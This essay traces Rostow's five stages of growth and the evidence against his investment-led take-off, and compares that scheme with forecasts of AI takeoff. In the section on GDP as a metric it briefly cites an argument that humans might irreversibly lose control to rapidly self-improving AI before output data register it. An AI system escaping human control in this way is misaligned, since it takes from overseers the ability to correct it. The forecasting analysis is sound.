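# Rostow's stages of growth as a template for forecasting AI takeoff

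## Rostow's five stages and the comparison with AI forecasts

Rostow's stages of growth are a theory of how countries become rich. In it, a modernizing economy passes through five stages, from farming, with a ceiling on what each person can produce, to mass consumption. The decisive change comes in the middle stage, a rapid "take-off" of two or three decades. Walt Whitman Rostow (1916–2003), an American economic historian, gave the theory its best-known form in a short book published in 1960.

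Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often resemble Rostow's scheme. Many set out levels of ability in order and include a brief period of very fast change, and many track the whole course on one measure, such as world output or the amount of computation used to train a model. Economic historians found serious faults in Rostow's scheme within months of the book's publication. Whether these AI forecasts have the same faults depends partly on what Rostow claimed.

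### A rival to Marx and a guide to aid

Rostow became professor of economic history at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1950. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, he was later John F. Kennedy's campaign strategist in 1960, then a State Department official, and then national security adviser during the Vietnam War. Rostow meant his book, subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, to replace Karl Marx's account of history, in which feudalism gives way to capitalism and capitalism to communism.

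*The Stages of Economic Growth* (Rostow, 1959), an article that sketched the scheme a year before the book, compares Rostow's theory with Marx's. Both begin with new discoveries and growing trade breaking up a traditional society, and both end in an abundance that frees people from the struggle for material things. Rostow thought the theories differed mainly in their view of human motives. As Rostow read him, Marx thought people were serious only about property and income, so politics and culture followed from the economy. In Rostow's account, people also want power, security and family life, and politics and culture also shape the economy. Marxists disliked the book. Kemp (1960) described it as offering "a comforting philosophy of history for the adherents of capitalism".

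Rostow also wanted his theory to be a template for aid programmes that would contain Soviet expansion, at a time when the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for influence in newly independent countries. Pearce's *Rostow, Kennedy, and the Rhetoric of Foreign Aid* follows his long campaign for this, which largely succeeded. In his first year as president, Kennedy launched the Alliance for Progress, the Peace Corps and the Agency for International Development. According to American Foreign Relations' *Development Doctrine and Modernization Theory*, the design and justification for these programmes came from modernization theory, the school of thought to which Rostow's stages belonged.

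In his 1961 message to Congress on aid, excerpted in American Foreign Relations' *Foreign Aid*, Kennedy called the 1960s a "Decade of Development" in which many poorer countries would make the transition into self-sustained growth. He also looked ahead to a day when nobody would need foreign aid. The second hope depends on the first, because if growth sustains itself after take-off, donors only need to support a country until then. Rostow's stages were therefore a forecast as well as a history, and the US government was spending money based on that forecast.

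### The five stages

Rostow opens the summary chapter of *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) by claiming that every society, in economic terms, falls into one of five categories.

In the traditional society, people either lack modern science and technology or do not apply them regularly, which caps output per head. Such societies can still change a great deal. They clear new land, improve irrigation and adopt new crops, and their populations rise and fall with harvests, wars and plagues. Rostow writes in the 1959 article that 75% or more of the workforce at this stage produces food.

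During the preconditions for take-off, a country acquires what industry will later need, including transport, more productive farms, banks and a class of people willing to take risks. The political mark of this stage is an effective centralized national state, which Rostow held was "almost universally" a necessary condition for take-off. In most countries the push came from the intrusion or threat of a more advanced power. Rostow cited the samurai who led Japan's modernization after 1868 and the Russian elite that had lost the Crimean War. Britain was the first country to complete this stage, so it had no industrial power ahead of it to react to.

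The take-off is the period in which growth becomes the economy's normal condition. Its best-known sign is a rise in net investment, the spending on new productive capital beyond what replaces worn-out capital, which may go from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. A few fast-growing industries lead the expansion, such as cotton textiles in Britain and railways in Germany and the United States. Because earlier industrial surges had died away, Rostow's take-off lasts about two decades, long enough to establish that the economy can redirect its investment after a shock and start growing again.

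In the drive to maturity, the country spreads modern technology beyond those first industries to most of its resources. Rostow considers a country mature when it has the skills to produce anything it chooses, though not everything. One sign of this stage is a shift from coal, iron and heavy engineering to machine tools, chemicals and electrical equipment.

The last stage is the age of high mass-consumption, marked by the cheap car. Rostow suggests Henry Ford's moving assembly line of 1913–14 as the turning point for the United States. He wrote that what would follow this stage was "impossible to predict", although he noticed that rich Americans were choosing to have larger families. He considered adding a stage based on babies but decided that it was too soon on the evidence of one country.

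Rostow attached approximate dates to the take-offs, and the 1959 article gives what he called "rough symbolic dates" for maturity:

| Country | Take-off | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | the two decades after 1783 | 1850 |
| United States | the several decades before 1860 | 1900 |
| Germany | 1850–1875 | 1910 |
| Japan | 1875–1900 | 1940 |
| Russia | about 1890–1914 | 1950 |

The gap from the start of take-off to maturity is roughly sixty years in each case. Rostow called this an oddity, since he had derived the two sets of dates independently, on different criteria, and had no argument or evidence to explain the regularity. He tentatively attributed it to six decades of compounding capital and three generations growing up taking growth for granted, but warned against being dogmatic about the exact length.

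Rostow dated the take-offs of India and China to the 1950s, so a reader who treated the sixty years between take-off and maturity as a rule would predict that both countries would mature in the 2010s. Rostow could not explain the sixty-year pattern, which makes it a weak basis for prediction. The same worry applies to any forecast that extends a trend without a reason for the trend to hold.

### What "AI takeoff" means

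Some writers use "AI takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, while others mean the period in which AI sharply speeds up its own development. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence takes its classic definition from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which takeoff speed is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the full range of human abilities, to superintelligence. The post adds that both terms are hard to define precisely.

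A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, uses an earlier starting point. It examines how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes a definition by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

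Rostow and Christiano mean quite different things by "takeoff." Rostow's take-off leaves a country growing at a steady rate that it can sustain. In Christiano's scenario the growth rate keeps climbing, from about 19% a year when output doubles in four years to 100% when it doubles in one. Many AI forecasters are asking whether the world economy will move beyond the ordinary exponential growth whose beginnings Rostow described.

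No AI forecaster appears to have modelled a forecast explicitly on Rostow. The forecasts can be compared with his stages in structure, but the shared word "takeoff" does not prove that they derive from his work. In *Singularity*, a reply to critics on a mailing list, Vinge was already sorting possible futures into a "hard takeoff", a "soft takeoff" and no singularity. (The singularity is the point at which machines smarter than humans make the future hard to foresee.) The discussion took place in September 1998, according to a selection of posts that includes one by Finney (1998). Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* describes a soft takeoff as a transition that lasts years and whose beginning and end may be disputed. In *Better word than "singularity"*, the blogger brad proposed "the Takeoff" as a name for the whole event and explained it as a sudden departure from the ground. That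 image could have come from aircraft alone. Some of these writers may have known Rostow's phrase, but their use of the word does not depend on it.

### One number for a whole process

GDP per capita is the value of a country's yearly output divided by its population. People often use it to stand for much more than output, since people in rich countries also tend to live longer and have better schools and more advanced technology. A forecaster uses a metric to stand in for a whole process in the same way, by tracking a number that has moved along with something broader and harder to measure. This does little harm as long as the parts of the process keep moving together.

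*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that faster growth in world output will come some time after the AI abilities that cause it, and that humans might irreversibly lose control over events in between. The post likens predicting AI from output trends to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperature. Planned Obsolescence prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, but this measure also lags. In its fast scenario, AI improves itself to far beyond human level within months while physical technology barely changes, so the measure would show very little until the software side of the takeoff was over. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive in weeks or even days.

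### The argument in four steps

The case against AI forecasts that resemble Rostow's scheme runs as follows:

1. Rostow's scheme relied on one aggregate number and on a sequence that every country follows.
2. Those two features caused the scheme's failures.
3. Some AI forecasts have the same two features.
4. So those forecasts will fail in the same ways.

Each step can be doubted separately.

The description of Rostow is open to doubt, especially the part about one number. If the number is meant to be GDP per capita, Rostow denied that maturity went with any particular level of consumption per head and expected some mature societies to be poor and others rich. If it is meant to be the investment rate, he called that way of defining take-off "essentially tautological" and warned that it could hide the other changes a society has to make.

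The universal sequence has more support. The HET Website summarizes the theory as holding that all developing countries "must pass through" the five stages, and Atkinson (2025), in *Rostow's The Stages of Growth Needs a Sixth Stage*, criticizes it for treating the fifth as the end point. Rostow objected to such readings in advance. In the introduction to *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1991 printing), he calls the stages "an arbitrary and limited way" of looking at history and says that they should bring out each nation's uniqueness as much as the uniformities. Yet he also sorted all societies into five categories and dated their passage from one to the next, so a reader who took the stages as a universal sequence did not misread the chapter very badly.

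The causal claim in step 2 is harder to establish. Later economists set out to test whether investment jumped during the periods Rostow named. If it did not, Rostow was wrong about how growth starts, but a version of the theory with ten indicators and several permitted routes could have contained the same mistake. A critic who blames the form of the scheme has to show that a looser or better-measured version would have done better on the same history. Kennedy's hopes for the 1960s raise a similar difficulty, because an aid programme can disappoint for political reasons unrelated to stages.

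Some AI forecasts fit this description and some clearly do not. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, reports that the company had drawn up a five-tier classification of its progress towards AGI, which looks much like Rostow's list. But a company can classify its progress in numbered tiers without predicting that every AI system must pass through them in order.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is a clear counterexample to the reliance on one number. The lab follows twelve economic indicators to avoid depending too much on any one of them, and compares each with its own record up to 2019. Two of the twelve, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, currently count as strong evidence of takeoff. Three count as mild evidence and seven, including output growth, as neutral, and the lab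 sees no decisive evidence overall. Someone who watched only one indicator could therefore conclude that a takeoff had begun or that nothing unusual was happening, depending on whether they chose capital's share or output growth.

Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion also assumes that the features do the same damage in the new setting. Any country that skipped a stage or went through the stages in a different order would be a counterexample to Rostow's sequence. AI has many developers, but the later ones borrow heavily from the leaders, so they are poor evidence about what the leaders will do next. A forecast about the frontier of AI might therefore avoid the counterexamples that Rostow's sequence faced from many separate national histories, but it would also lack the check those histories provided. Rostow declined to add a sixth stage because he had only one case to go on,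 and a forecaster of AI takeoff does not have even one complete case.

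## What Rostow measured

Most of Rostow's tests for a stage concerned technology, industry and politics. Readers often take his stages as income brackets, but he relied on income per head much less than some later schemes, which sort countries by it. The Minneapolis Fed's *Stages of Economic Growth Revisited*, for instance, counts a country as taking off once its income per head has grown by an average of 1% a year for 25 years.

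### Income per head in the five stages

Output per head matters most in the first and last of Rostow's stages. In the first stage, it cannot rise above a ceiling. The last stage, mass consumption, requires incomes high enough for many people to buy more than food, shelter and clothing. Rostow gave no figure for the ceiling or for those incomes. He also treated mass consumption partly as a choice, since a rich and technically capable society could spend its resources on welfare programmes or military power instead.

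Rostow judged maturity by how widely a country had applied modern technology, so he could call the Soviet Union of the 1950s mature although more than 40% of its workers were still in farming. It had the capital, managers and technicians to modernize further, but its leaders had chosen to use them elsewhere. Britain qualified by about 1850, although Rostow presumed that its income per head was then low for a mature economy. He saw "no fixed connexion" between maturity and consumption per head, which also depends on how many people share a country's resources and how it distributes income.

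He still held this view a quarter of a century later. In an essay in *Pioneers in Development* (Meier and Seers, 1984), Rostow proposed judging modernization by how efficiently a country had absorbed the technology available to it. Income per head grouped India and China, which had some sophisticated industries, with Mali and Haiti, and ranked Libya equal to France. He admitted that income was the more convenient measure. His alternative had no unit, and he dated maturity by his own judgement.

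Take-off is the stage most closely tied to output per head, but Rostow was interested in how fast output per head grew. His earliest definition, from 1952 and quoted in *Historical growth modelling*, was "an increase in the volume and productivity of investment" that leads to a sustained rise in real income per head. He then wrote *The take-off into self-sustained growth* (1955) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The version he published in the *Economic Journal* in 1956 uses the rate of change of output per head as its criterion, not the level, so a poor country could be taking off while a richer one stagnated.

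### Three conditions for take-off

In the 1960 book, Rostow required three things to be present together. Deaver (1970), in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, quotes them in full. In brief, they are:

- Productive investment rises from about 5% of national income or less to over 10%.
- One or more substantial manufacturing sectors develop and grow fast.
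- The country has, or quickly acquires, political, social and institutional arrangements that spread growth beyond the modern sector and keep it going.

Rostow gave a number only for the investment condition. He did not specify how fast a manufacturing sector had to grow or how large it had to be. The condition about institutions is even harder to check, because it includes part of the result it is supposed to explain. Nobody can be sure that a country's institutions will sustain growth until the growth has lasted.

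Deaver measured this condition by government consumption as a share of output, while acknowledging that this did not match Rostow's idea precisely. The mismatch is serious because a government can raise its share of output by enlarging its army, which need not help a new industry spread its methods to the rest of the economy.

### The arithmetic behind the threshold

Rostow took his investment figures from the development economist W. Arthur Lewis, according to Boianovsky (2015), in *Beyond capital fundamentalism*, a history of how economists came to treat capital as the main source of growth. Lewis thought that every developed country had at some point raised its investment from 5% of income or less to 12% or more. The reasoning behind such figures fits in one line:

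growth of output per head ≈ (investment rate ÷ capital-output ratio) − population growth

The capital-output ratio in this formula is the amount of new capital that goes with one extra unit of yearly output. Lewis observed values between 3 and 4. With a ratio of 3.5, a country needs $3.50 of new capital for each extra dollar of yearly output.

If a country with an income of $100 invests $5, its output rises by $1.43, or 1.43%. With its population growing by 1.25% a year, roughly India's rate when Lewis wrote, output per head grows by only about 0.2% a year and would take almost four centuries to double. If the country invests $10 instead, output grows by 2.86% and output per head by about 1.6%, so output per head doubles in about 43 years.

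Doubling the investment rate therefore makes growth per head nine times as fast. At the lower rate, nearly all the extra output goes to supporting a larger population, while at the higher rate less than half of it does. This helps explain why a rise from 5% to 10% could look like the difference between stagnation and modern growth.

Nothing special happens at 10%, however. In the formula, each additional percentage point of investment adds the same amount, just under 0.3 points of growth. The only natural threshold is the investment rate at which output merely keeps up with population, about 4.4% in this example. That threshold moves when the other numbers change:

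| Capital-output ratio | Population growth | Growth per head, investing 5% | Growth per head, investing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 3.5 | 1.25% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0% | 1.25% |
| 3.5 | 2.5% | −1.1% | 0.4% |

A country whose population grew by 2.5% a year would have to invest more than 14% of its income to match the 1.6% growth in the second row. So even if the formula were exactly right, Rostow's figures would suit some countries much better than others.

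Rostow acknowledged a deeper problem with the formula when he called the investment definition of take-off "essentially tautological". Economists calculate the capital-output ratio by dividing a country's investment by the increase in its output. When that ratio is put back into the formula, investment cancels out, leaving the growth rate they started with. The formula is therefore true of every economy in every year, whatever made it grow. Using it to forecast growth requires assuming that the ratio will stay the same when investment rises.

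Boianovsky describes a 1966 study that casts doubt on that assumption. Harvey Leibenstein compared the ratio with short-run growth in 18 countries and found that the ratio was lower where growth was faster. He concluded that the ratio depended on growth, which came mainly from technical progress. The correlation alone cannot establish the direction of cause, since the formula also gives faster growth when the ratio is low. But it is a problem for a planner who holds the ratio fixed to calculate how much growth an extra dollar of investment will produce.

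Economists usually call this the Harrod-Domar formula, after Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, who were mainly studying why industrial economies swing between boom and slump. Boianovsky argues that development planners adapted Harrod and Domar's equations for a different purpose, and that neither man believed a country could double its long-run growth just by doubling its saving.

### Leading sectors

Rostow also explained take-off through the growth of particular industries. A new industry tends to grow very fast at first, then slow down as it runs out of easy improvements and its customers buy what they need. An economy can grow steadily for a century only if new industries keep taking over from those that are slowing. Rostow called the fast-growing industries that stimulate growth in the others "leading sectors".

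Rostow divided economic history into stages because industries surge and fade, so he could mark off each period by its leading industries. If every industry grew at the same constant rate, any boundary between stages would be arbitrary. The order in which industries led could differ between countries, depending on their resources and their governments' policies. Sweden took off with timber and railways, and later moved from timber to wood pulp and paper, and from iron ore to high-grade steel.

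Rostow described several ways one growing industry could change a whole economy. The industry raises output per head directly. Its profits go to people who save a large share of them and invest in more production. It buys from other manufacturers, and its workers need towns to be built. It can also create conditions, such as cheaper transport, that help the next leading sector start. In this account, the investment rate rises because an industry is already growing quickly.

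### Fishlow's two theories

In 1965 the economic historian Albert Fishlow reviewed the proceedings of the International Economic Association's 1960 conference on take-off in Konstanz. He argued that Rostow had two theories of take-off, one about leading sectors and one about total saving, and had never connected them. Deaver summarizes the argument at length.

The theories disagree about what holds a poor country back. In the saving theory, the country has worthwhile projects but cannot pay for them. In the sector theory, it has the money but lacks an industry whose growth would make further investment profitable. A foreign loan would help with the first problem but might do very little for the second. A country can have either problem or both, but Rostow moved between the two explanations without stating when each applied.

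In his 1984 essay, Rostow replied that he had connected the theories all along. Growth in the leading sectors, he argued, raises investment across the economy, and the richer economy then buys more from those sectors. He wrote that if he could start again, he would say at the outset that higher investment was at least as much a result of earlier growth in particular industries as a cause of growth.

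This makes the direction of cause clearer, but economists still can't work out from it how large a leading sector has to be, or how much investment it will bring about. Robert Solow, a leading growth theorist, had asked Rostow at Konstanz for the theory's starting conditions, rules of behaviour and parameters (the fixed numbers in a model). Rostow answered that a country needed a minimum stock of transport and other basic infrastructure, and businesses that adopted new techniques. He put no figure on the minimum, and conceded that in one sense the problem "may not be soluble". Fishlow's objection therefore stands, because Rostow described how the two theories might fit together but not in a way that anyone could use to calculate anything.

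Fishlow thought the saving theory had fared badly but the sector theory still offered many insights. Evidence could count against the sector theory too. Rostow had credited American railways with helping to create a machinery industry before 1860, but Fishlow pointed out that nearly all the firms that built locomotives had grown out of businesses already making machinery for textile mills and steamboats.

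### Why the investment rate became the test

The saving theory spread because governments could use it. A planner chose a growth target and calculated the investment it required. Jan Tinbergen, an economist who advised on development planning, recalled that planners then worked out how much of this a country could finance itself and covered the rest with foreign aid. In the example above, a country that saves 5% of its income and wants output per head to grow by 1.6% a year must invest 10%, so donors have to supply the other 5%. Planners could use the sector theory to identify a railway or a textile industry that might be worth supporting, but they could not use it to calculate a total for an aid budget.

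The simpler version also suited the way economists worked. In his essay in Meier and Seers, Rostow blames the popularity of the Harrod-Domar formula in the 1950s, which made it natural to treat investment as an independent cause. It was much harder to model many industries at once. The simpler version has also lasted in reference works. According to the encyclopedia entry *take-off point*, Rostow's theory assumes that levels of capital investment are crucial to starting growth. Rostow complained in 1971 that without leading sectors the link between growth and new technology vanished into "the mists of the Harrod-Domar equation". He had helped cause the confusion by putting the investment figures at the top of his list of conditions.

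The same simplicity made the saving theory easier to test. An economic historian with the figures can check whether investment roughly doubled as a share of national income during the decades Rostow named. No single test like this exists for leading sectors. If evidence shows that railways mattered less in one country than Rostow thought, as Fishlow's did, a defender can propose a different industry.

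The claim that Rostow's scheme relied on one aggregate number is therefore wrong about GDP per capita but partly right about the investment rate. That rate was one of three conditions for takeoff, itself one of five stages, but planners made it the centre of the theory. If investment did not jump when Rostow's figures implied it would, that would be a failure of the planners' version and a fair warning to AI forecasters who tie takeoff to a threshold in a single measure. It would not settle whether a few fast-growing industries can transform an economy.

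## Whether investment jumped at take-off

Rostow's figures imply that a country doubles its investment rate within about two decades, an increase steep enough to show up even in rough statistics. Simon Kuznets, a Harvard economist and pioneer in measuring national income, looked for such an increase. He criticized Rostow's scheme at the Konstanz conference in 1960 and the next year published a survey of long-term investment trends in many countries.

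### Kuznets's series

Deaver gives the main figures, drawing on a summary by Everett Hagen, who had worked with Rostow on development problems at MIT. They cover seven of the thirteen countries for which Rostow's book gave take-off dates:

| Country | Rostow's take-off | Net investment as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | England and Wales: 4% in 1700–40, 5.5% in 1740–70, 6.5% in 1770–1800. United Kingdom: 10% in the 1860s |
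| United States | 1843–60 | No figures before 1869 |
| Germany | 1850–73 | 8.4% in the 1850s, 11.6% in the 1870s |
| Sweden | 1868–90 | 5.5% in the 1860s, 10% in the 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96, still under 10% when the First World War began |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | Rose much as Rostow's theory suggests |
| Argentina | from 1935 | Well above 10% for most of 1900–30, below 10% in the 1930s and the Second World War, 11.5% in 1945–54 |

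Only Canada fits Rostow's claim that investment jumps at take-off. Argentina invested heavily for decades before its supposed take-off and then cut back just as the take-off was meant to begin. Rostow could answer that Argentina lacked one of his other two conditions, since he never claimed that investment was enough by itself. That would not explain Sweden, where, on his dates, growth had become self-sustaining by 1890, some forty years before investment reached 10%. The Swedish figures are uncertain, though, because only gross investment was available and the net figures assume that 40% of it replaced worn-out capital.

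Britain matters most because it was Rostow's original case and its figures go back furthest before take-off. The British averages are less damaging to his claim than they look, since a thirty-year average can hide a jump. If investment had stayed at 5.5% until 1783 and then climbed steadily to 10% by 1802, the average for 1770–1800 would have been about 6.6%, almost the same as the 6.5% in the table.

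British investment rose slowly and did not reach 10% until the 1860s, whereas if it had jumped at take-off, it should have stayed at 10% or more after 1802. It gained about 0.04 percentage points a year between the late eighteenth century and the 1860s, while Rostow's figures require about 0.25.

### Gaps in the record

Kuznets thought his figures cast serious doubt on take-off as a distinct stage, but he called the evidence "not conclusive". For the United States, Germany and Japan, the figures start only once the take-off was under way or over, so nobody knew how low investment had been beforehand. Japan's series starts nine years into the take-off, so the country's investment rate could have doubled from 3% to 6% before then without appearing in the data, although 6% would still be below Rostow's 10%.

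Historical data were scarce for national income as well as investment. Broadberry (2016), in *The Characteristics of Modern Economic Growth Revisited*, notes that in 1966 Kuznets still had national income estimates from before 1850 for only Britain, the United States and France.

Kuznets agreed with Rostow that investment rises as economies modernize. In *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963), he lists a growing share of investment among the marks of modern growth, along with industrialization, the growth of cities and changes in what people buy. He disagreed about how fast investment rises and whether the rise could distinguish take-off from the stages before and after it.

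Newer estimates for Britain support Kuznets on how fast investment rose. According to VoxEU's *Capital and economic growth in Britain, 1270–1870*, investment's share of output was much larger by 1870 but had grown far more gradually than Rostow suggested. Domestic investment had barely reached 10% of output by the 1860s, or only 14% including British investment overseas.

The same research casts doubt on how much the extra investment raised living standards. Broadberry and de Pleijt found that Britain's total output grew mainly because the country used more labour and capital, but output per head grew more from rising productivity than from additional capital per worker. The population grew so fast during the Industrial Revolution that the capital stock, as Broadberry puts it, "barely kept pace", and much of the new investment went into equipping a larger workforce.

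### Deaver's test on 46 countries

Deaver tried to get around the lack of historical data by studying countries that might be taking off in his own time. The United Nations had published national accounts for 1950 to 1966, a period nearly long enough to cover one take-off. Deaver took 46 countries that another economist, Magdi El-Kammash, had sorted into five levels of development. For each country, he fitted a straight line to gross investment as a share of output and extended the line to cover twenty years. If Rostow was right, the countries whose investment share doubled should cluster near the bottom of El-Kammash's ranking.

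Eight countries doubled their investment share, and four of them were among the twelve least developed: Malaysia, the Philippines, South Korea and Nigeria. Pakistan would have been the fifth, but Deaver excluded it because it had only seven years of data. On average, the investment share roughly doubled in the least developed group and rose by only 14% in the next group up. Deaver concluded that distinct changes occur over short periods and that take-off may have recognizable features after all.

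The result is weaker than it looks, because if the eight doublings were spread at random among the 46 countries, at least four would fall in the lowest group about one time in nine. Three of the eight doublings were in Switzerland, Luxembourg and Japan, which were already in the most developed group.

El-Kammash scored countries on infant deaths, illiteracy, the size of the farm sector and their investment share in 1955. Every country in the lowest group had therefore invested less than 15% of its output that year, and six of the seven countries in the next group ranked higher only because they had invested at least that much. Countries chosen for low investment have more room to double it, so some of the contrast between the two groups also comes from how El-Kammash defined them.

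Deaver's test also does not show whether the countries that doubled their investment kept growing. South Korea did, but in the Philippines, according to later figures, growth in output per head fell from 2.6% a year in 1950–75 to 0.7% a year over the next 25 years.

### Counting take-offs

Later economists mostly looked for take-offs in growth itself, since income estimates cover more countries and go back further than investment data. *Reliving the 50s* (Easterly 2006) responded to a revival of Rostow's ideas. The United Nations, the British government and the economist Jeffrey Sachs had argued that poor countries were stuck in a "poverty trap", and that a large increase in aid and investment would free them to grow.

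Easterly first tested for the poverty trap, which should have kept the poorest countries stagnant. But the poorest fifth of countries in 1950 had multiplied their income per head by 2.25 by 2001, compared with 2.47 for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Poor countries that received little aid grew about as fast as those that received a lot. The 28 poorest countries did fall behind after 1985, but 11 of them had not been among the poorest in 1950, so they had not been stuck there all along. Many poor countries were already growing, so they could not take off from stagnation.

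Easterly then defined a take-off as a lasting move from roughly zero growth to steady growth. Output per head had to change by no more than 0.5% a year in one period, then grow by more than 1.5% a year in every later period. Of 44 developing countries with long records, five met this definition: Hong Kong, India, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand.

As a check, Easterly ran a second test that allowed growth of up to 1% before the take-off but required more than 2% afterwards. Six countries passed, but only South Korea and Thailand had also passed the first test. The other four were China, Indonesia, Taiwan and Vietnam. Hong Kong, India and Singapore passed the first test but failed the second because they had spent a period growing at about 1.5%. Easterly counts nine take-offs in 127 countries, which seems to leave out Japan, the only rich country to qualify.

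Britain fails Easterly's test. Its output per head grew by 0.3% a year in 1700–1820 and 1.3% in 1820–70, and growth did not pass 1.5% until after 1960. A test that the first industrial country fails is too strict as a general test of Rostow. Easterly designed it only to check whether poor countries had made the abrupt leap that advocates of aid were promising.

Aizenman and Spiegel (2007), in *Takeoffs*, used a much less strict definition, under which one country could take off several times. They defined stagnation as a five-year period in which growth per head averaged less than 1% a year, and counted a take-off if growth then averaged more than 3% a year for at least five years, starting within a decade. In data on 146 countries, they found 241 periods of stagnation, and take-offs followed 131 of them.

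The number of take-offs therefore depends heavily on the rule:

| Study | What counts | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Easterly | Growth near zero, then permanently above 1.5% | 5 of 44 developing countries |
| Easterly | Growth within 1% of zero, then permanently above 2% | 6 of 44 developing countries |
| Easterly | As in the first row, but with a statistical method choosing the dates | 1 of 139 countries |
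| Easterly | No significant growth, then significant growth, with dates chosen the same way | 4 of 139 countries |
| Aizenman and Spiegel | Growth below 1% for five years, then above 3% for at least five | 131 of 241 periods of stagnation |

Studies that don't require prior stagnation also find many growth accelerations. Aizenman and Spiegel cite a study by Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik that found more than 80, including China's in 1990, when its growth was already above 4%. In *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations*, Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues judged each country against its own trend and volatility, and found 134 accelerations in 181 countries between 1951 and 2023.

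Most of the gap between Easterly's counts and those of Aizenman and Spiegel comes from how long growth has to last. Only 46% of Aizenman and Spiegel's take-offs lasted eight years or more, so about a quarter of the periods of stagnation led to growth that long. Rostow's take-off lasts around twenty years, and growth is supposed to continue afterwards. Easterly's definition is closer to Rostow's on this point, although nobody can apply it until decades after a take-off.

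Different methods can give very different results, as they do for Morocco. Aizenman and Spiegel list it as one of three countries whose take-offs lasted thirty years or more. They count a take-off as lasting until average growth since its start falls below 3%, so a fast start can make up for slow years later. In the income estimates Easterly used, Morocco grew by only 0.9% a year in 1950–75 and 1.6% in 1975–2001, and does not qualify as a take-off. Another difficulty is that Morocco's investment share was falling steeply in the years up to 1966, according to Deaver's data.

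### Investment in the countries that took off

Easterly also checked whether investment was high in the developing countries that passed either of his tests. In 1950–75 Singapore invested 43% of its output, more than any other country in the sample, and Hong Kong invested 31%. But China, India, Indonesia and Taiwan invested between 9% and 14%, all in the lower half of the world ranking. Overall, investment did not predict which countries took off.

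This evidence is about the level of investment, whereas Rostow's claim was about a rise. Easterly had no investment figures from before 1950, so he could not test for a jump directly. South Korea's investment looks unremarkable as an average, at 19% of output, but in Deaver's data it climbs from about 8% towards 19% over twenty years, the kind of rise Rostow described. South Korea also received more aid relative to its income than any other country Easterly compared.

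Jones and Olken (2005), in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, estimated how much of the change in growth came from capital and how much from productivity. They found that physical capital accumulation played a negligible role when growth took off, so even where investment rose, the rise usually explains little of the faster growth.

### Rostow's reply of 1990

Rostow thought that Kuznets eventually came to agree with him. In *Coda*, his reflections on the debate as of 1990, he argues that Kuznets's 1971 book *Economic Growth of Nations* modified three of the positions behind his original attack. At Konstanz, Kuznets had denied that there was a clear line between the preconditions and take-off, considered the data too poor to show a substantial rise in investment, and insisted on studying growth in the aggregate. Yet in 1971 he decided that the start of modern growth could be dated, and he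 gave dates for eight countries, which Rostow found "quite consistent" with his own.

This is a concession on dating. Rostow's most formidable critic reached similar dates by his own route, so Rostow had not simply invented the timing. But historians can date the start of a slow change as well as a fast one, and Kuznets's dates do not show that the transition was over in twenty years or that investment doubled.

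Rostow later argued, in a 1984 essay, that growth itself raises investment. If so, investment could rise well after take-off had begun, and the slow rise in British and Swedish investment would be weaker evidence against the idea of a take-off. But a planner could not then use the 10% threshold to tell whether a take-off was coming.

Even the break in Britain's growth looks less sharp than it did in 1971. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per head grew by 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and by 0.48% between 1700 and 1870. The later rate is almost four times as high, but at that pace output per head still takes about 145 years to double.

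In his 2016 paper, Broadberry argues that sustained growth came from the economy shrinking less often. Spain's income per head grew from the 1460s to the 1590s and then declined for most of a century. Britain stopped having such reversals, so its income could keep rising without faster growth in good periods. This supports Rostow's idea that growth became the normal condition, but not his date of 1783, because Britain's continuous rise began after 1650, more than a century earlier.

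A sudden start to growth and a jump in investment can each occur without the other. Canada's investment rose on Rostow's schedule, but its output per head had been growing by 1.3% a year since 1820, so it did not take off from stagnation. Japan went from almost no growth before 1870 to 1.5% a year afterwards while investing well under 10% of its income. South Korea had both. Rostow's reply supports the claim that some countries began to grow at a time that historians can identify, but not that a doubling of investment marks that time.

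## Whether countries followed one sequence

Countries might have modernized in the order Rostow described even without a jump in investment. The order matters to a forecaster because a country's current stage helps predict its future only if the stages follow one another reliably.

### What a stage theory has to establish

Kuznets drew up five requirements for any theory of stages, which Deaver lists:

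1. Each stage has testable marks, shared by all growing economies or an important group of them.
2. Those marks, at least in combination, occur in no other stage.
3. The theory explains how the stage arises from the one before, beyond saying that the earlier stage prepared for it.
4. The theory explains how the stage leads to the next one.
5. The theory states which cases it covers.

Kuznets doubted that take-off had unique features, because much of what Rostow placed in that stage had already happened during the preconditions stage. The historian J. H. van Stuijvenberg found the other boundaries similarly hard to draw. He thought that, by Rostow's criteria, the preconditions stage in Western Europe could have begun with the crusades, around 1600, or in the mid-eighteenth century, and he saw no essential difference between take-off and the drive to maturity.

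Kuznets asked for the links between stages to be explained because a claim that one stage comes before another can mean three things. The order may be true by definition. A second marriage always comes after a first, but this doesn't help anyone predict who will marry again. The order may be causal, as when a mine needs a railway to get its coal to market. A causal order should hold in new cases unless something else, such as a canal, can do the same job. Or people may only have observed the order so far, so the next country could break it without warning.

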